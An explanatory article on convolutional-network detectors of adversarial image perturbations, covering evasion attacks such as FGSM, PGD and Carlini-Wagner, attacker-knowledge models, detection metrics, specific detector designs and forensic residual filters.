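# Convolutional neural networks that detect tampered inputs, and how far they reduce evasion attacks

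## What is an evasion attack, and how is a detector's effect on it measured?

In an evasion attack, someone alters an input to a trained model so that the model gives a wrong output. The attacker doesn't change the model, unlike in a poisoning attack, which interferes with training. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example, and the alteration is usually too small for people to notice. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reproduces the best-known illustration, a photograph of a panda with a faint pattern of noise added. The classifier's output changes to "gibbon", although the photograph looks the same to a person.

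The idea of an evasion attack is older than deep learning. In a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces it to theoretical work from 1988 and attacks on spam filters in 2004. The current wave of research began around 2013, when two groups independently found that gradient optimisation, explained below, produces adversarial examples efficiently. Researchers have since fooled speech recognisers, malware classifiers and video classifiers. Some attacks also work on physical objects, such as printed spectacle frames used against face recognition and black and white stickers on road signs.

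A classifier can be defended by making it classify altered inputs correctly, or by adding a detector and leaving the classifier unchanged. A detector scores each input for signs of tampering and rejects those that score above a threshold. For images, the detector is often a convolutional neural network (CNN) or a test of how a CNN responds. Carlini and Wagner (2017) write in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* that researchers turned to detection because most attempts at correct classification had failed.

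NIST's 2025 taxonomy defines the goal of evasion as generating samples whose classification the attacker can change to any chosen class, often with minimal perturbation. It rates detecting such samples as about as hard as designing other defences against them. It names three kinds of mitigation that have proved resilient, none of which is a detector: adversarial training (training on adversarial examples with their correct labels), randomised smoothing (taking the most likely prediction under random noise) and formal verification (proving properties of the model's output). On 9 November 2026 NIST published a draft successor, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), by Vassilev, Oprea, Fordyce and colleagues, with comments open until 18 December, but the 2025 text is still the finished reference on evasion and detection. Evasion is among the draft's keywords, but in the bulletin announcing it,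 NIST (2026) describes a focus on attacks on agentic systems, in which a model plans and carries out actions, and mentions neither evasion nor the detection of altered inputs.

### How a CNN turns pixels into a class

A computer represents a greyscale image as a grid of numbers, one for each pixel, and a colour image as three such grids. A CNN's basic operation, convolution, slides a small grid of weights, called a filter or kernel, across the image. At each position, the network multiplies every weight by the pixel value beneath it and adds up the products.

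A 3×3 filter with weights of −1 down its left column, 0 down the middle and 1 down the right detects vertical edges. At each position in the image, it multiplies the pixel values by the weights and adds the results. Over a patch of even grey, the positive and negative terms cancel and the sum is 0. Over a vertical edge with pixel values of 10 on the left and 200 on the right, the sum is 3 × (200 − 10) = 570. The grid of these sums is a feature map, which here shows where the image has vertical edges. A layer applies many filters and produces a feature map for each. Training sets the filters' weights.

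A CNN stacks such layers, so that later filters work on the feature maps of earlier ones and can respond to textures, then to parts of objects. Between layers there is usually a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. In Carlini and Wagner's notation, layer i computes

Fⁱ(x) = ReLU(Aⁱ · Fⁱ⁻¹(x) + bⁱ)

where Aⁱ is a matrix of weights and bⁱ a vector of offsets. (In a convolutional layer most of the matrix is zeros, and the same few filter weights recur throughout it.) The last layer outputs one number for each class, the logit, written Z(x)ᵢ for class i. A final function, the softmax, converts logits into probabilities that add up to 1. Logits of 5, 3 and 1 for "cat", "dog" and "truck" become roughly 87%, 12% and 2%, and the network's answer is "cat".

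Research on detectors often uses two collections of images, MNIST and CIFAR-10. MNIST holds 70,000 greyscale handwritten digits of 28×28 pixels. CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour images of 32×32 pixels, showing ten kinds of object. It is considerably harder to classify, and the networks that Carlini and Wagner used reached 91.5% accuracy on it, compared with 99.4% on MNIST.

### From gradients to altered images

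Training uses a measure of error called the loss, L(θ, x, y), where θ is the network's weights, x is the image and y is the correct label. The loss is large when the network assigns y a low probability. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights gives, for each weight, how much the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. Training repeatedly adjusts all the weights by a small amount in the direction that lowers the loss.

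Backpropagation can also compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. An attacker who has the network therefore keeps the weights fixed and changes the pixels in the direction that raises the loss.

Goodfellow and colleagues, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), hypothesised that changes too faint to see can fool neural networks because the networks behave too much like linear functions. Suppose that a class score were a weighted sum of pixel values between 0 and 1. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 such values. If the weights average 0.01 in size and the attacker moves each value by 0.03 in whichever direction helps the attack, each change shifts the score by only 0.0003 on average, but together they shift it by 3,072 × 0.01 × 0.03, or about 0.92. A larger image has more values, so equally faint changes can add up to a larger shift.

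The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change that the attacker may make, and it must be stated with the distance used to measure it. L∞ is the largest change to any single pixel value, and L2 is the ordinary Euclidean distance between the two images. The alteration just described has an L∞ size of 0.03 and an L2 size of about 1.7, so budgets that use different distances cannot be compared directly.

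Three attacks account for much of the testing of detectors. The **fast gradient sign method** (FGSM), from the same paper by Goodfellow and colleagues, takes one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

For each pixel value, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) works out whether an increase or a decrease would raise the loss, then shifts all the values by ε at once in those directions. To push the image towards a chosen target class t, the attacker replaces the correct label y with t and subtracts the step instead of adding it. The method is crude and needs only one pass of backpropagation, but in one of the original experiments a maxout network (a type of neural network then in use) misclassified 89.4% of the adversarial examples, with an average confidence of 97.6%. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) stresses that FGSM was designed for speed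 and does not look for the smallest change that would work.

**Projected gradient descent** (PGD) is, as *Improving Deep Learning Model Robustness Against Adversarial Attack* (2022) puts it, a multi-step variant of FGSM. In its L∞ form each step is

xₖ₊₁ = Proj(xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₖ, y)))

where α is a step size smaller than ε and Proj returns the image to the nearest point within the budget. The intuition is to take many small steps, recompute the gradient after each, and undo whatever exceeds the limit. This helps because a network is only approximately linear, so a gradient computed at the original image becomes a poor guide some distance away from it. PGD also has a defensive use. Madry and colleagues, in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), treated robustness as a contest in which the attacker picks the perturbation that maximises the loss and the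 trainer picks the weights that minimise this worst-case loss. In practice they replaced the training images with their adversarial versions and trained as usual.

FGSM and PGD fix a budget and look for the most damage within it. The **Carlini-Wagner (C&W) attack** looks for the smallest change that achieves a given result. In the L2 version that Carlini and Wagner used against detectors, the attacker solves

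minimise ‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · ℓ(x′)

with ℓ(x′) = max( max{Z(x′)ᵢ : i ≠ t} − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

The attacker looks for an image as close as possible to the original that puts the target class t ahead of every other class by a margin of κ. Suppose that the logits are 8 for "cat" and 5 for the target, "dog", with all others lower. Then ℓ is 3, and it falls as the "dog" logit catches up. With κ = 0, ℓ stops falling once the two logits are equal, so the resulting image only just crosses into the wrong class. With κ = 5, the optimisation continues until "dog" leads by 5, which requires more distortion but gives a more confident error. The attacker uses binary search to find a constant c that balances the two terms, because a value that is too small leaves the label unchanged and one that is too large distorts the image more than necessary.

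The choice of logits over probabilities matters because probabilities vary over several orders of magnitude during the search, so no single value of c suits them all, whereas logits usually vary by about one order of magnitude. Carlini and Wagner considered FGSM too weak to use in their evaluation, so a detector's score against FGSM alone deserves little weight.

### What the attacker knows

The same detector can look excellent or useless depending on what the attacker knows about it. Carlini and Wagner distinguish three cases.

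An *unaware attacker* ("zero-knowledge") attacks the classifier without knowing that a detector exists. A *partly informed attacker* ("limited-knowledge") knows what kind of detector is in use and how the defender trained it, but doesn't have its trained parameters or the exact training data. A *fully informed attacker* ("perfect-knowledge") has the parameters of both the classifier and the detector, and can mount an adaptive attack, which optimises against both together.

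A partly informed attacker, who doesn't know the detector's parameters, can train a substitute detector by the same method on similar data, attack the substitute with full knowledge of it, and submit the resulting images to the real system. This can work because adversarial examples often transfer, meaning an image that fools one network tends to fool another, even one with a different training set.

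The three cases also suggest an order of testing. A detector that fails against an unaware attacker will fail against the others, since they can run the same attack. A detector that withstands a fully informed attack should also withstand a partly informed one, provided the fully informed attack was well built. This condition matters because Carlini and Wagner found that the most obvious loss function for an adaptive attack often makes a defence look much stronger than it is.

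NIST uses the more common terms white-box (full knowledge of the system), black-box (little or no knowledge, perhaps with the ability to submit queries) and gray-box (anything in between). These terms do not correspond exactly to how much the attacker knows about the detector. An unaware attacker may know every weight of the classifier, which many papers would call a white-box attack, and still know nothing about the detector. A reported success against "white-box attacks" is therefore ambiguous unless the paper specifies whether the attacker knew the classifier, the detector or both.

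### Counting what gets through

A detector makes two kinds of error, so describing its performance takes at least two numbers. The *detection rate*, or true-positive rate, is the share of adversarial examples that it rejects. The *false-positive rate* is the share of clean inputs that it wrongly rejects. Lowering the threshold raises both. A detection rate quoted alone is close to meaningless, because any detector can reach 100% by rejecting everything. When Carlini and Wagner tested two early detectors on CIFAR-10, a dataset the detectors' designers had made no claims about, a detection rate of 70% came with a false-positive rate of 40%.

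Many papers summarise a detector's performance across all thresholds in one number, the *AUC*, which is the area under the curve that plots detection rate against false-positive rate. The AUC equals the probability that the detector scores a random adversarial example as more suspicious than a random clean input, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

A detector can have a high AUC and still be unusable. For example, it might give 90% of clean images lower scores than every adversarial example, and the other 10%, perhaps the blurred or oddly lit ones, higher scores than every adversarial example. Its AUC would be 0.90, but at any threshold that keeps the false-positive rate below 10%, it would catch no attacks.

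None of these figures gives the share of attacks that succeed against the whole system. For that, three more are needed. The *attack success rate* is the share of attacked inputs that the classifier gets wrong, leaving the detector out of account. The *bypass rate* is the share of adversarial examples which fool the classifier that the detector accepts. The *joint success rate* is the share of attacked inputs that the classifier gets wrong and the detector accepts, and it is the product of the other two:

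joint success rate = attack success rate × bypass rate

The chance that the classifier errs and the detector accepts the input is the chance that the classifier errs, times the chance that the detector accepts the input given that the classifier erred. This follows from the definition of conditional probability.

Suppose an attacker alters 1,000 images and the classifier gets 950 of them wrong. The detector rejects 90% of those 950, so 95 get through, and the joint success rate is 0.95 × 0.10 = 9.5%. Suppose the attacker then learns of the detector and optimises again, raising the bypass rate from 10% to 57%. If the classifier still gets 950 wrong, the joint success rate rises to about 54%.

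| | Attacker ignores the detector | Attacker optimises again |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 95% | 95% |
| Bypass rate | 10% | 57% |
| Joint success rate | 9.5% | about 54% |
| Reduction in successful attacks due to the detector | 90% | 43% |

The second column applies only if fooling the detector doesn't make the attack less effective against the classifier. It may well do so, because the image has to fool both within the same perturbation budget. In that case, the attack success rate also has to be measured again.

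The bypass rate is 100% minus the detection rate only if both are computed over the images that fooled the classifier. Some evaluations compute the detection rate over all attacked images, including the 50 in this example that the classifier still got right. The terms "bypass rate" and "joint success rate" are also not standard, and NIST's glossary defines AUC but neither of these.

### Rare attacks and false alarms

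The calculation above covers only attacked images. In most deployments nearly all inputs are clean, which changes the practical effect of a given false-positive rate.

If 100 of 100,000 inputs are attacks, a detector with a 90% detection rate and a 5% false-positive rate will catch 90 attacks and wrongly reject 4,995 of the 99,900 clean inputs. Only about one in 56 of its rejections will be a real attack. For false alarms to equal catches, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09% with no loss of detection, and few detectors that perform well at 5% would still perform well at that rate.

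How much this matters depends on what happens after a rejection. 4,995 false alarms may be tolerable if the system only asks the user to take another photograph, but probably not if a human analyst has to review each one. NIST describes a commercial detector of phishing web pages that passes uncertain cases to security analysts. Among 4,600 such cases, researchers identified 100 adversarial examples, again about 2%, though the system had flagged the pages as hard to classify, not as tampered with. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred the images without using gradients.

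## How is a CNN trained to tell a perturbed image from a clean one?

The simplest way to build a detector is to train a network to classify images as clean or tampered. The defender trains an image classifier, attacks it, and uses the clean and attacked images as the detector's two training classes. The early designs, from 2016 and 2017, differ mainly in whether the detector takes its input from the pixels or from the classifier's inner layers.

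### A second network that works from pixels

Gong, Wang and Ku (2017), in *Adversarial and Clean Data Are Not Twins*, trained a detector that has no connection to the classifier it protects. The procedure has three steps:

1. Train a classifier on clean images in the usual way.
2. Use its gradients to make an adversarial version of every training and test image.
3. Mix the clean and adversarial training images, label them 0 and 1, and train a second network to tell them apart.

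The attack (FGSM or its targeted variant) cut the classifier's accuracy from 99% to 2% on MNIST, from 83% to 15% on CIFAR-10 and from 94% to 25% on SVHN, a set of house-number photos. The detector flagged practically every adversarial test image and wrongly rejected at most about 1% of the clean ones.

These figures overstate how well the method works, because FGSM's equal-sized shifts leave an unusually regular trace. On MNIST, where the background is plain black, this trace alone can reveal the attack. Carlini and Wagner found that one apparent statistical difference between clean and adversarial MNIST images came from the border pixels, which are often exactly 0 in clean images and slightly above 0 in adversarial ones. CIFAR-10 photographs have no such border, so the CIFAR-10 result is better evidence of how well the method works.

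The detector's accuracy also depends heavily on the size of the perturbation, ε. Gong and colleagues trained a detector on CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.03 and tested it at several values of ε. It caught 99.97% of perturbed images at 0.03 and all of them at 0.1 and 0.3, but only 0.3% at 0.01. This may be because the detector's score rises roughly in proportion to ε. Training would then put the threshold somewhere between the scores of clean images (ε = 0) and those of the training attacks (ε = 0.03), perhaps at the level that corresponds to 0.015, and the detector would catch larger perturbations and miss smaller ones. An attacker could evade it by using smaller perturbations than the defender expected, though fewer of those images would fool the classifier. The comparison doesn't include the classifier's accuracy at 0.01, so it doesn't show how many of the missed images fooled the classifier.

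A detector trained on FGSM also failed against the Jacobian-based saliency map approach (JSMA), which changes one pixel at a time, and a detector trained on JSMA failed against FGSM. Training on both gave over 99% accuracy on each. Gong and colleagues compare the two attacks to unrelated datasets. A network trained on CIFAR-10 does badly on SVHN, but a single network can learn both. A defender can therefore cover several attacks if they are known in advance.

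Gong and colleagues also attacked the detector itself in a second round, but failed to disguise the adversarial images. They used the same gradient-sign methods, which are weak for this purpose, so their failure is little evidence that the detector would stop a determined attacker.

### An extra class in the classifier

Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017) built the detector into the classifier in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*. A digit classifier with ten outputs gains an eleventh, and the network is trained to assign adversarial examples to it. The system rejects an input when the softmax gives the eleventh class the highest probability. This design needs no second network, but adding it to a finished classifier requires retraining, which changes the classifier's weights. The defender then has to check that accuracy on clean inputs has not dropped.

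Grosse and colleagues argue that this should work. A classifier learns an approximation of how each class is distributed. If adversarial examples of a class followed the distribution the classifier had learned for it, the classifier would label them correctly and they wouldn't be adversarial. So they must follow some other distribution, and in principle a model can learn to tell the two apart. The argument doesn't establish that a network can find the difference from a limited number of examples, or that the next attack will produce the same one. Grosse and colleagues accept both restrictions, and tested only existing attacks.

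The experiments used MNIST, a set of Android malware and a set of medical data on microRNA. With the extra class, the model detected over 80% of adversarial examples on two of the three datasets. On the third it detected few, but the attacker needed a perturbation 2.5 times as large to mislead it. Whether this protects the model depends on how large a perturbation the attacker can make without it being noticed.

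Adversarial examples made on a separate, undefended model were more likely to end up in the extra class than those computed directly on the defended model. This is probably because an attacker who follows the defended model's gradients also steers away from the extra class, its eleventh output, while the undefended model has no such output to avoid.

### A branch off the classifier's inner layers

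Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017), in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, left the classifier as it was and gave the detector access to its feature maps. They first trained the classifier on clean images, then made one adversarial example from each training image. This gives a dataset twice the original size, half clean (label 0) and half adversarial (label 1). They then froze the classifier's weights and trained a small CNN that branches off at one of the classifier's layers. Its output, p_adv, is the estimated probability that the input is adversarial. Training minimises the cross-entropy

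J = −[ z · log p_adv + (1 − z) · log(1 − p_adv) ]

where z is the label. If the detector outputs 0.9 for an adversarial image, the loss is about 0.11. If it outputs 0.9 for a clean image, the loss is about 2.3, so confident mistakes cost far more than confident correct answers save.

Freezing the classifier keeps its accuracy on clean images unchanged and keeps the adversarial examples, which depend on its exact weights, valid throughout training. Because the dataset is balanced, the detector can't score well by labeling every image clean. But the balance also means that p_adv is accurate only when half of all inputs are attacks. Where attacks are rare, p_adv is far too high, and the defender has to account for this when setting the threshold.

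The main test used CIFAR-10 and a 32-layer residual network (ResNet), a CNN in which each block of layers adds its output to its input. The classifier reached 91.3% accuracy on clean test images. Metzen and colleagues attacked it with FGSM, DeepFool, and L∞ and L2 versions of the basic iterative method, a close relative of PGD that takes ten small steps. DeepFool treats the classifier as linear around the current image, moves the image to the nearest class boundary, and repeats this until the label changes. For FGSM and the L∞ iterative method, ε ranged from 1 to 4 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255, or about 0.004 to 0.016 on a scale of 0 to 1. These changes are smaller than those Gong and colleagues trained on.

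Against FGSM and the iterative method, the detector worked best when attached to a middle layer of the classifier, where the features are already fairly abstract but the feature maps still have their full resolution. Against DeepFool, attaching it to a deeper layer worked better.

These attacks targeted only the classifier, not the detector. The detector's accuracy was above 80% for every attack that pushed the classifier's accuracy below 30%, and above 90% for every attack that pushed the classifier's below 10%. A larger ε generally fooled the classifier more often but also made the attack easier to detect. FGSM was the weakest attack overall, and DeepFool was among the strongest.

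These accuracies come from a test set that is half clean and half adversarial, so they reflect both the detection rate and the false-positive rate. An accuracy of 90% could mean a detection rate of 90% with 10% false positives, or 80% with none. At worst, a detector with 90% accuracy misses 20% of adversarial examples, so the joint success rate is at most 20%. Without a detector, the same attacks succeed on more than 90% of images. This is a large reduction, but it may come with a false-positive rate too high for most deployments.

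Metzen and colleagues repeated the test on larger photographs, from ten randomly chosen classes of ImageNet. The classifier was VGG16, an older CNN, and the test set had only 500 images. The detector's accuracy was at least 85% in every setting except the L2 iterative attack with the smallest budget, where it was no better than chance. A detector trained on the same attack with three times the budget recognised those same images with 78% accuracy, so they did contain a learnable trace that the first detector had not learned.

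All these results are for an unaware attacker; Carlini and Wagner later defeated the detector completely with a fully informed attack.

### Which attacks a trained detector recognises

A defender rarely knows which attack to expect, so it matters how a detector trained on one attack performs against others. Metzen and colleagues tested every combination of training attack and test attack. The table gives the detector's percentage accuracy on the ten ImageNet classes; chance is 50%.

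| Trained on | FGSM | Iterative, L∞ | Iterative, L2 | DeepFool, L2 | DeepFool, L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 89 | 84 | 66 | 61 | 80 |
| Iterative, L∞ | 88 | 87 | 74 | 66 | 83 |
| Iterative, L2 | 63 | 61 | 90 | 78 | 69 |
| DeepFool, L2 | 84 | 81 | 88 | 85 | 83 |
| DeepFool, L∞ | 89 | 89 | 87 | 81 | 91 |

Detectors tend to carry over from stronger attacks to weaker ones. A detector trained on L2 DeepFool reached 84% on FGSM, but one trained on FGSM reached only 61% on L2 DeepFool. Similarly, detectors trained with a small perturbation size (ε) mostly recognised larger perturbations, while those trained with a large ε mostly missed smaller ones, as Gong and colleagues also found. It would therefore be sensible to train on the strongest attack available, using the smallest ε that still fools the classifier.

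The pattern isn't dependable, though. On CIFAR-10, detectors trained on DeepFool did poorly against the other attacks, while those trained on the iterative method did fairly well against DeepFool. The L∞ and L2 versions of the same attack were nearly interchangeable on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet a detector trained on the L2 iterative attack reached only 61% on its L∞ version. A defender couldn't have predicted these results from the strength of the attacks alone. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025), which includes detector sub-networks among its categories, concludes that particular defences tend to resist particular attacks and that no single mechanism covers them all.

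### Why such small changes leave a trace

Metzen and colleagues use Tanay and Griffin's idea of a tilted boundary to explain how a network can learn to recognise changes that people can't see. Real photographs lie close to a thin surface, the data manifold, in the space of all possible pixel grids. Training determines where the boundary between two classes crosses this surface, but has much less effect on the angle at which it crosses, because hardly any training images lie away from the surface.

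In a simplified example, images have only two coordinates, x and y. Cats lie at x = 1 and dogs at x = −1, and y is always within 0.01 of 0. A vertical boundary at x = 0 would separate the classes well, and an attacker would have to move a cat by 1 to have it classified as a dog. The nearly horizontal boundary x + 20y = 0 separates the clean images just as well, but the attacker can cross it by moving a cat only 0.05, almost straight down. That move is tiny compared with the distance of 2 between cats and dogs, but it is five times the largest normal value of y, so a detector that measures y would easily catch the attack.

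Li and Li (2016), in *Adversarial Examples Detection in Deep Networks with Convolutional Filter Statistics*, had already seen a similar pattern in a real network. They took the outputs of one layer of a VGG network for 50,000 clean and 4,000 adversarial images and applied principal component analysis (PCA), which describes data along new axes ordered by how much the data vary. The adversarial images were mixed in with the clean ones along the two axes with the most variation, but some lay five or even ten standard deviations from the mean along axes with very little variation. *Adversarial Examples Detection and Analysis with Layer-wise Autoencoders* (2020) also found that adversarial examples lay off the manifold in a network's hidden layers, most clearly in the deepest.

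The tilted boundary explains why detection is possible, but doesn't guarantee it. A small detector can only learn the directions in which attacks leave the manifold if those directions are fairly regular. In the two-dimensional example the manifold is a single line, but an image can leave its manifold in thousands of directions. Metzen and colleagues infer from their detector's success that the attacks they tested leave in consistent directions, and accept that less regular attacks would be hard to detect. They didn't measure how far their adversarial images lay from the manifold, so the explanation remains a plausible hypothesis.

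An attacker who knows which directions the detector measures can avoid them. Li and Li abandoned a detector based on the low-variation axes for this reason, although its accuracy easily exceeded 99%. Those axes contribute almost nothing to the image classifier's decision, so an informed attacker could erase the perturbation's trace there without weakening the attack much.

The trace may also disappear when the classifier is made more robust. According to *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks* (2021), adversarial images produce novel feature vectors in ordinary networks, but after adversarial training, the images that still fool the classifier produce features resembling those of clean images. If so, a detector that relies on unusual features will work worst on the classifiers that are hardest to fool.

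### Filter statistics in place of a second network

Li and Li settled on a detector much simpler than a CNN. A convolutional layer with K filters produces K feature maps, and the values in each map form a distribution. For each filter, Li and Li recorded the minimum, the maximum and the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. They added a PCA statistic that measures how far the layer's outputs are from the mean along each axis, relative to the normal spread. One image thus yields a set of distributions, which matters because the differences they had seen in PCA were clear only across many images.

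A chain of support vector machines (SVMs, a standard kind of classifier that predates deep learning) then works through the layers in order. The first SVM uses statistics from the first convolutional layer. It accepts images that are clearly clean and passes the rest to the second SVM, which also uses statistics from the second layer, and so on. On a VGG network, the first SVM accepted more than 80% of clean images and no adversarial ones.

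The chain rejects an image only if every stage finds it suspicious, so the rates multiply. If each of K stages has detection rate tᵢ and false-positive rate fᵢ on the images that reach it, then overall

detection rate = t₁ · t₂ · … · t_K  and  false-positive rate = f₁ · f₂ · … · f_K

Each added stage quickly reduces false positives but also misses a few more adversarial examples. On AlexNet, an early CNN with five convolutional layers, Li and Li set each stage to keep 97% of the adversarial examples that reach it, so five stages together keep about 86%.

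The chain reached 83.4% accuracy and an AUC of 0.907 on AlexNet, and 90.7% accuracy on VGG-16, against adversarial images made by L-BFGS, an early optimisation method. The best single layer reached 79% accuracy on AlexNet and 84% on VGG-16. Li and Li also tested the AlexNet detector on images produced by an evolutionary algorithm, and it reached 97.3% accuracy without having trained on any. This is limited evidence that the detector generalises, because those images look nothing like photographs, which makes them easy to tell from clean ones, and they aren't evasion attacks in the sense of small changes to a real input. The AUC stayed above 0.90 in a separate test on DeepFool, but Li and Li had trained the detector on DeepFool images for that test.

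The design was expected to resist attackers who follow gradients, because the statistics it uses aren't smooth functions of the image. It is doubtful that at least the maxima among these statistics provide such resistance, since max-pooling layers also take maxima, and networks with these layers train by backpropagation without difficulty.

### Learning from clean images alone

The detectors described so far all learn from examples of attacks, so they struggle with attacks that weren't in their training data. Mumcu and Yilmaz (2025), in *Universal and Efficient Detection of Adversarial Data*, avoid this by training only on clean images. They reason that every evasion attack must use a small change to the input to cause a large change in the output, so the disturbance should be smaller in the early layers than in the late ones.

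Layer Regression detects adversarial images by training a small network with two hidden layers to predict the classifier's final feature vector, just before the output, from a sample of its earlier layers. For a clean image, the prediction is close. For an adversarial image, the early layers still look nearly normal, so the prediction stays near the clean image's feature vector, but the actual vector has moved. The detection score is the squared error between the predicted and actual vectors.

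Choosing the layers involves a compromise. The attack barely disturbs the first layer, but the final features are hard to predict from it. They can be predicted well from a layer near the end, but the attack has disturbed that layer too. Mumcu and Yilmaz got good results by picking three layers at random and using the middle 60% of each one's output. On ResNet-50, for example, they used the 5th, 8th and 13th convolutional layers.

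Mumcu and Yilmaz tested their detector, Layer Regression, against seven attacks on six classifiers, using images from ImageNet and CIFAR-100. Three of the classifiers were CNNs and three were transformers, a newer design that doesn't rely on convolution. The attackers knew the classifier but not the detector. Layer Regression's average AUC was 0.98, and its lowest in any combination was 0.85. The best of six other defences that need little computation averaged about 0.64, but five of those six weren't designed as detectors, and Mumcu and Yilmaz converted them by checking whether they changed the predicted label. EPS-AD, a detector based on an image-generating diffusion model, is a fairer comparison. It was about as accurate as Layer Regression in a smaller test, but took 3 seconds per image, compared with 0.0004 seconds for Layer Regression.

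The clean set contained only images that the classifier got right, which probably raises the scores somewhat. Clean images that confuse the classifier are likely to be odd in other ways too, and a real system would have to handle them without false alarms. In a test on one transformer, when the attacker optimised against the detector, the AUC fell to about 0.80, even though Mumcu and Yilmaz had added randomness to the detector as a countermeasure.

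*Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks* traces vulnerability to the early layers and finds that retraining only those layers is enough to make a network robust. This finding and the idea of a growing disturbance can both be right, because a weakness in the early layers may let the disturbance in, and the later layers may then enlarge it until it is easy to measure.

### Moving a detector to a new classifier

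Detectors that use a classifier's inner layers stop working when the owner replaces the classifier, because a different network represents the same image by different numbers. In *GraphRectify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) tried to preserve what such a detector has learned.

Their detector summarises four stages of the classifier as four vectors of 128 numbers each. It treats these as the nodes of a small graph and links them more strongly the more similar they are. After two rounds in which each node mixes in information from the others, a final network computes the probability that the image is adversarial. When a new classifier arrives, the graph part and the final network stay frozen. Training adjusts only the parts that produce the four vectors, along with a small correction to each:

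corrected vector = v_new + 0.1 · tanh( R(v_new, v_old) )

Here v_new comes from the new classifier, v_old comes from the old classifier for the same image, and R is a small trained network. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, the correction can't change any number by more than 0.1. Having to run the old classifier alongside the new one adds computation to every prediction.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far moved detectors between two sizes of ResNet, in both directions, and from a ResNet to MobileNetV2, a CNN designed for phones. They used CIFAR-10, SVHN and STL-10, another set of small photographs. The attacks targeted the classifier and the detector together. Averaged over all conditions, GraphRectify had an AUC of 0.877, compared with 0.840 for a detector trained from scratch on the new classifier. Without the correction, its AUC fell to 0.819. The old detector, used without adaptation, had an AUC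 of 0.299, well below chance, perhaps partly because the attacks also pushed its scores down.

GraphRectify's advantage depends on having enough data. With 1% of the training data, a detector trained from scratch scored higher, at 0.789 against 0.764. From 5% upwards GraphRectify led, and its lead was largest for the move to MobileNetV2, at 0.850 against 0.781. But the detector trained from scratch received little training, at most 100 updates on CIFAR-10 and STL-10, while GraphRectify began with a graph already trained on the old classifier. Short training can't easily explain the whole gap, since the gap was wider on SVHN (0.938 against 0.819), where the detector received up to 600 updates.

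These AUCs may overstate how well GraphRectify would detect a well-adapted attack. A longer attack should be better able to both fool the classifier and evade the detector, yet GraphRectify detected the 100-step attack best, with an AUC of 0.912, and single-step FGSM worst, with 0.836. Vashagh and Razavi-Far gave the two aims equal weight in every attack, and the longer attacks may have mostly optimized for fooling the classifier. Even against these attacks, GraphRectify's accuracy at the standard threshold of 0.5 was only 71%.

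## What do networks built to find edited images and hidden messages contribute?

Researchers in two fields were already looking for faint changes in images when research on adversarial examples began to grow quickly. Image forensics is the search for signs that someone has edited a photograph. Steganalysis is the search for messages that someone has hidden in an image by slightly changing its pixel values (steganography). Researchers in both fields found that a detector works better if it first removes the image's visible content and keeps the noise.

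### Why an ordinary CNN loses the trace

An image classifier should give the same answer whether a photograph of a cat is sharp or slightly grainy. Training therefore rewards it for responding to shapes and textures and ignoring fine noise. According to *Noise and Edge Based Dual Branch Image Manipulation Detection* (2022), ordinary CNNs tend to learn what an image shows rather than how someone manipulated it.

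Some common layers also remove noise directly. Average pooling replaces each small block of values with its mean. If four neighbouring pixels all have the value 100 and an attack changes them to 102, 98, 98 and 102, their mean is still 100, so a network that averages them straight away cannot detect the change.

An adversarial perturbation changes the classifier's output because the attacker has shaped it to survive these layers and come out as evidence for the wrong class. By then, the features may carry little information about whether a "dog" feature came from fur or from noise.

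### Subtracting the picture

Forensic methods use a high-pass filter, which removes smooth content and keeps abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels. It predicts each pixel from its neighbours and subtracts the actual value, leaving a residual.

Take a 3×3 patch in which the eight neighbours are 100 and an attack has raised the centre to 102. If the filter gives each neighbour a weight of 1/8 and the centre a weight of −1, the residual is

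8 × (1/8 × 100) − 102 = −2

If the same patch were brighter, with neighbours of 200 and a centre of 202, the residual would still be −2, because calculating it removes the picture content and leaves the alteration.

Real images also have edges, where this average predicts badly. If the left and middle columns of the patch are 10 and the right column is 200, the average of the neighbours is 81.25, and the residual at the untouched centre is 71.25. An alteration of 2 would be hard to notice in a residual that large. A better filter for this patch gives each of the four direct neighbours a weight of 1/2 and each of the four diagonal ones −1/4, which predicts 10 and leaves a residual of 0. No single filter works well everywhere, so steganalysts use many.

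*Rich Models for Steganalysis of Digital Images* (Fridrich and Kodovský, 2012) combined many such filters into the spatial rich model (SRM). *Detection based Defense against Adversarial Examples from the Steganalysis Point of View* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) describes how it works. The model computes residuals with 45 predictors, some of which take the minimum or maximum of several simpler residuals. It rounds the residuals to a few levels and counts how often each combination of four neighbouring values occurs. A conventional classifier uses the resulting 34,671 counts to decide whether the image is clean.

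The SRM's filters are fixed. In 2016, Bayar and Stamm, in *A Deep Learning Approach to Universal Image Manipulation Detection*, let a CNN learn them instead, but restricted its first layer to filters of this kind. As Gragnaniello, Marra and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of adversarial attacks against CNN-based image forgery detectors*, state the rule, each 5×5 filter w must satisfy

w(0,0) = −1  and  Σ w(l,m) = 1, summed over all positions except the centre

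All the weights then add up to 0, so a patch of even brightness always gives a residual of 0. Training otherwise sets the weights to whatever best exposes an edit. Bayar and Stamm reported an average accuracy of 99.10% at recognising several kinds of editing and, in *Constrained Convolutional Neural Networks*, up to 99.97% for a later version.

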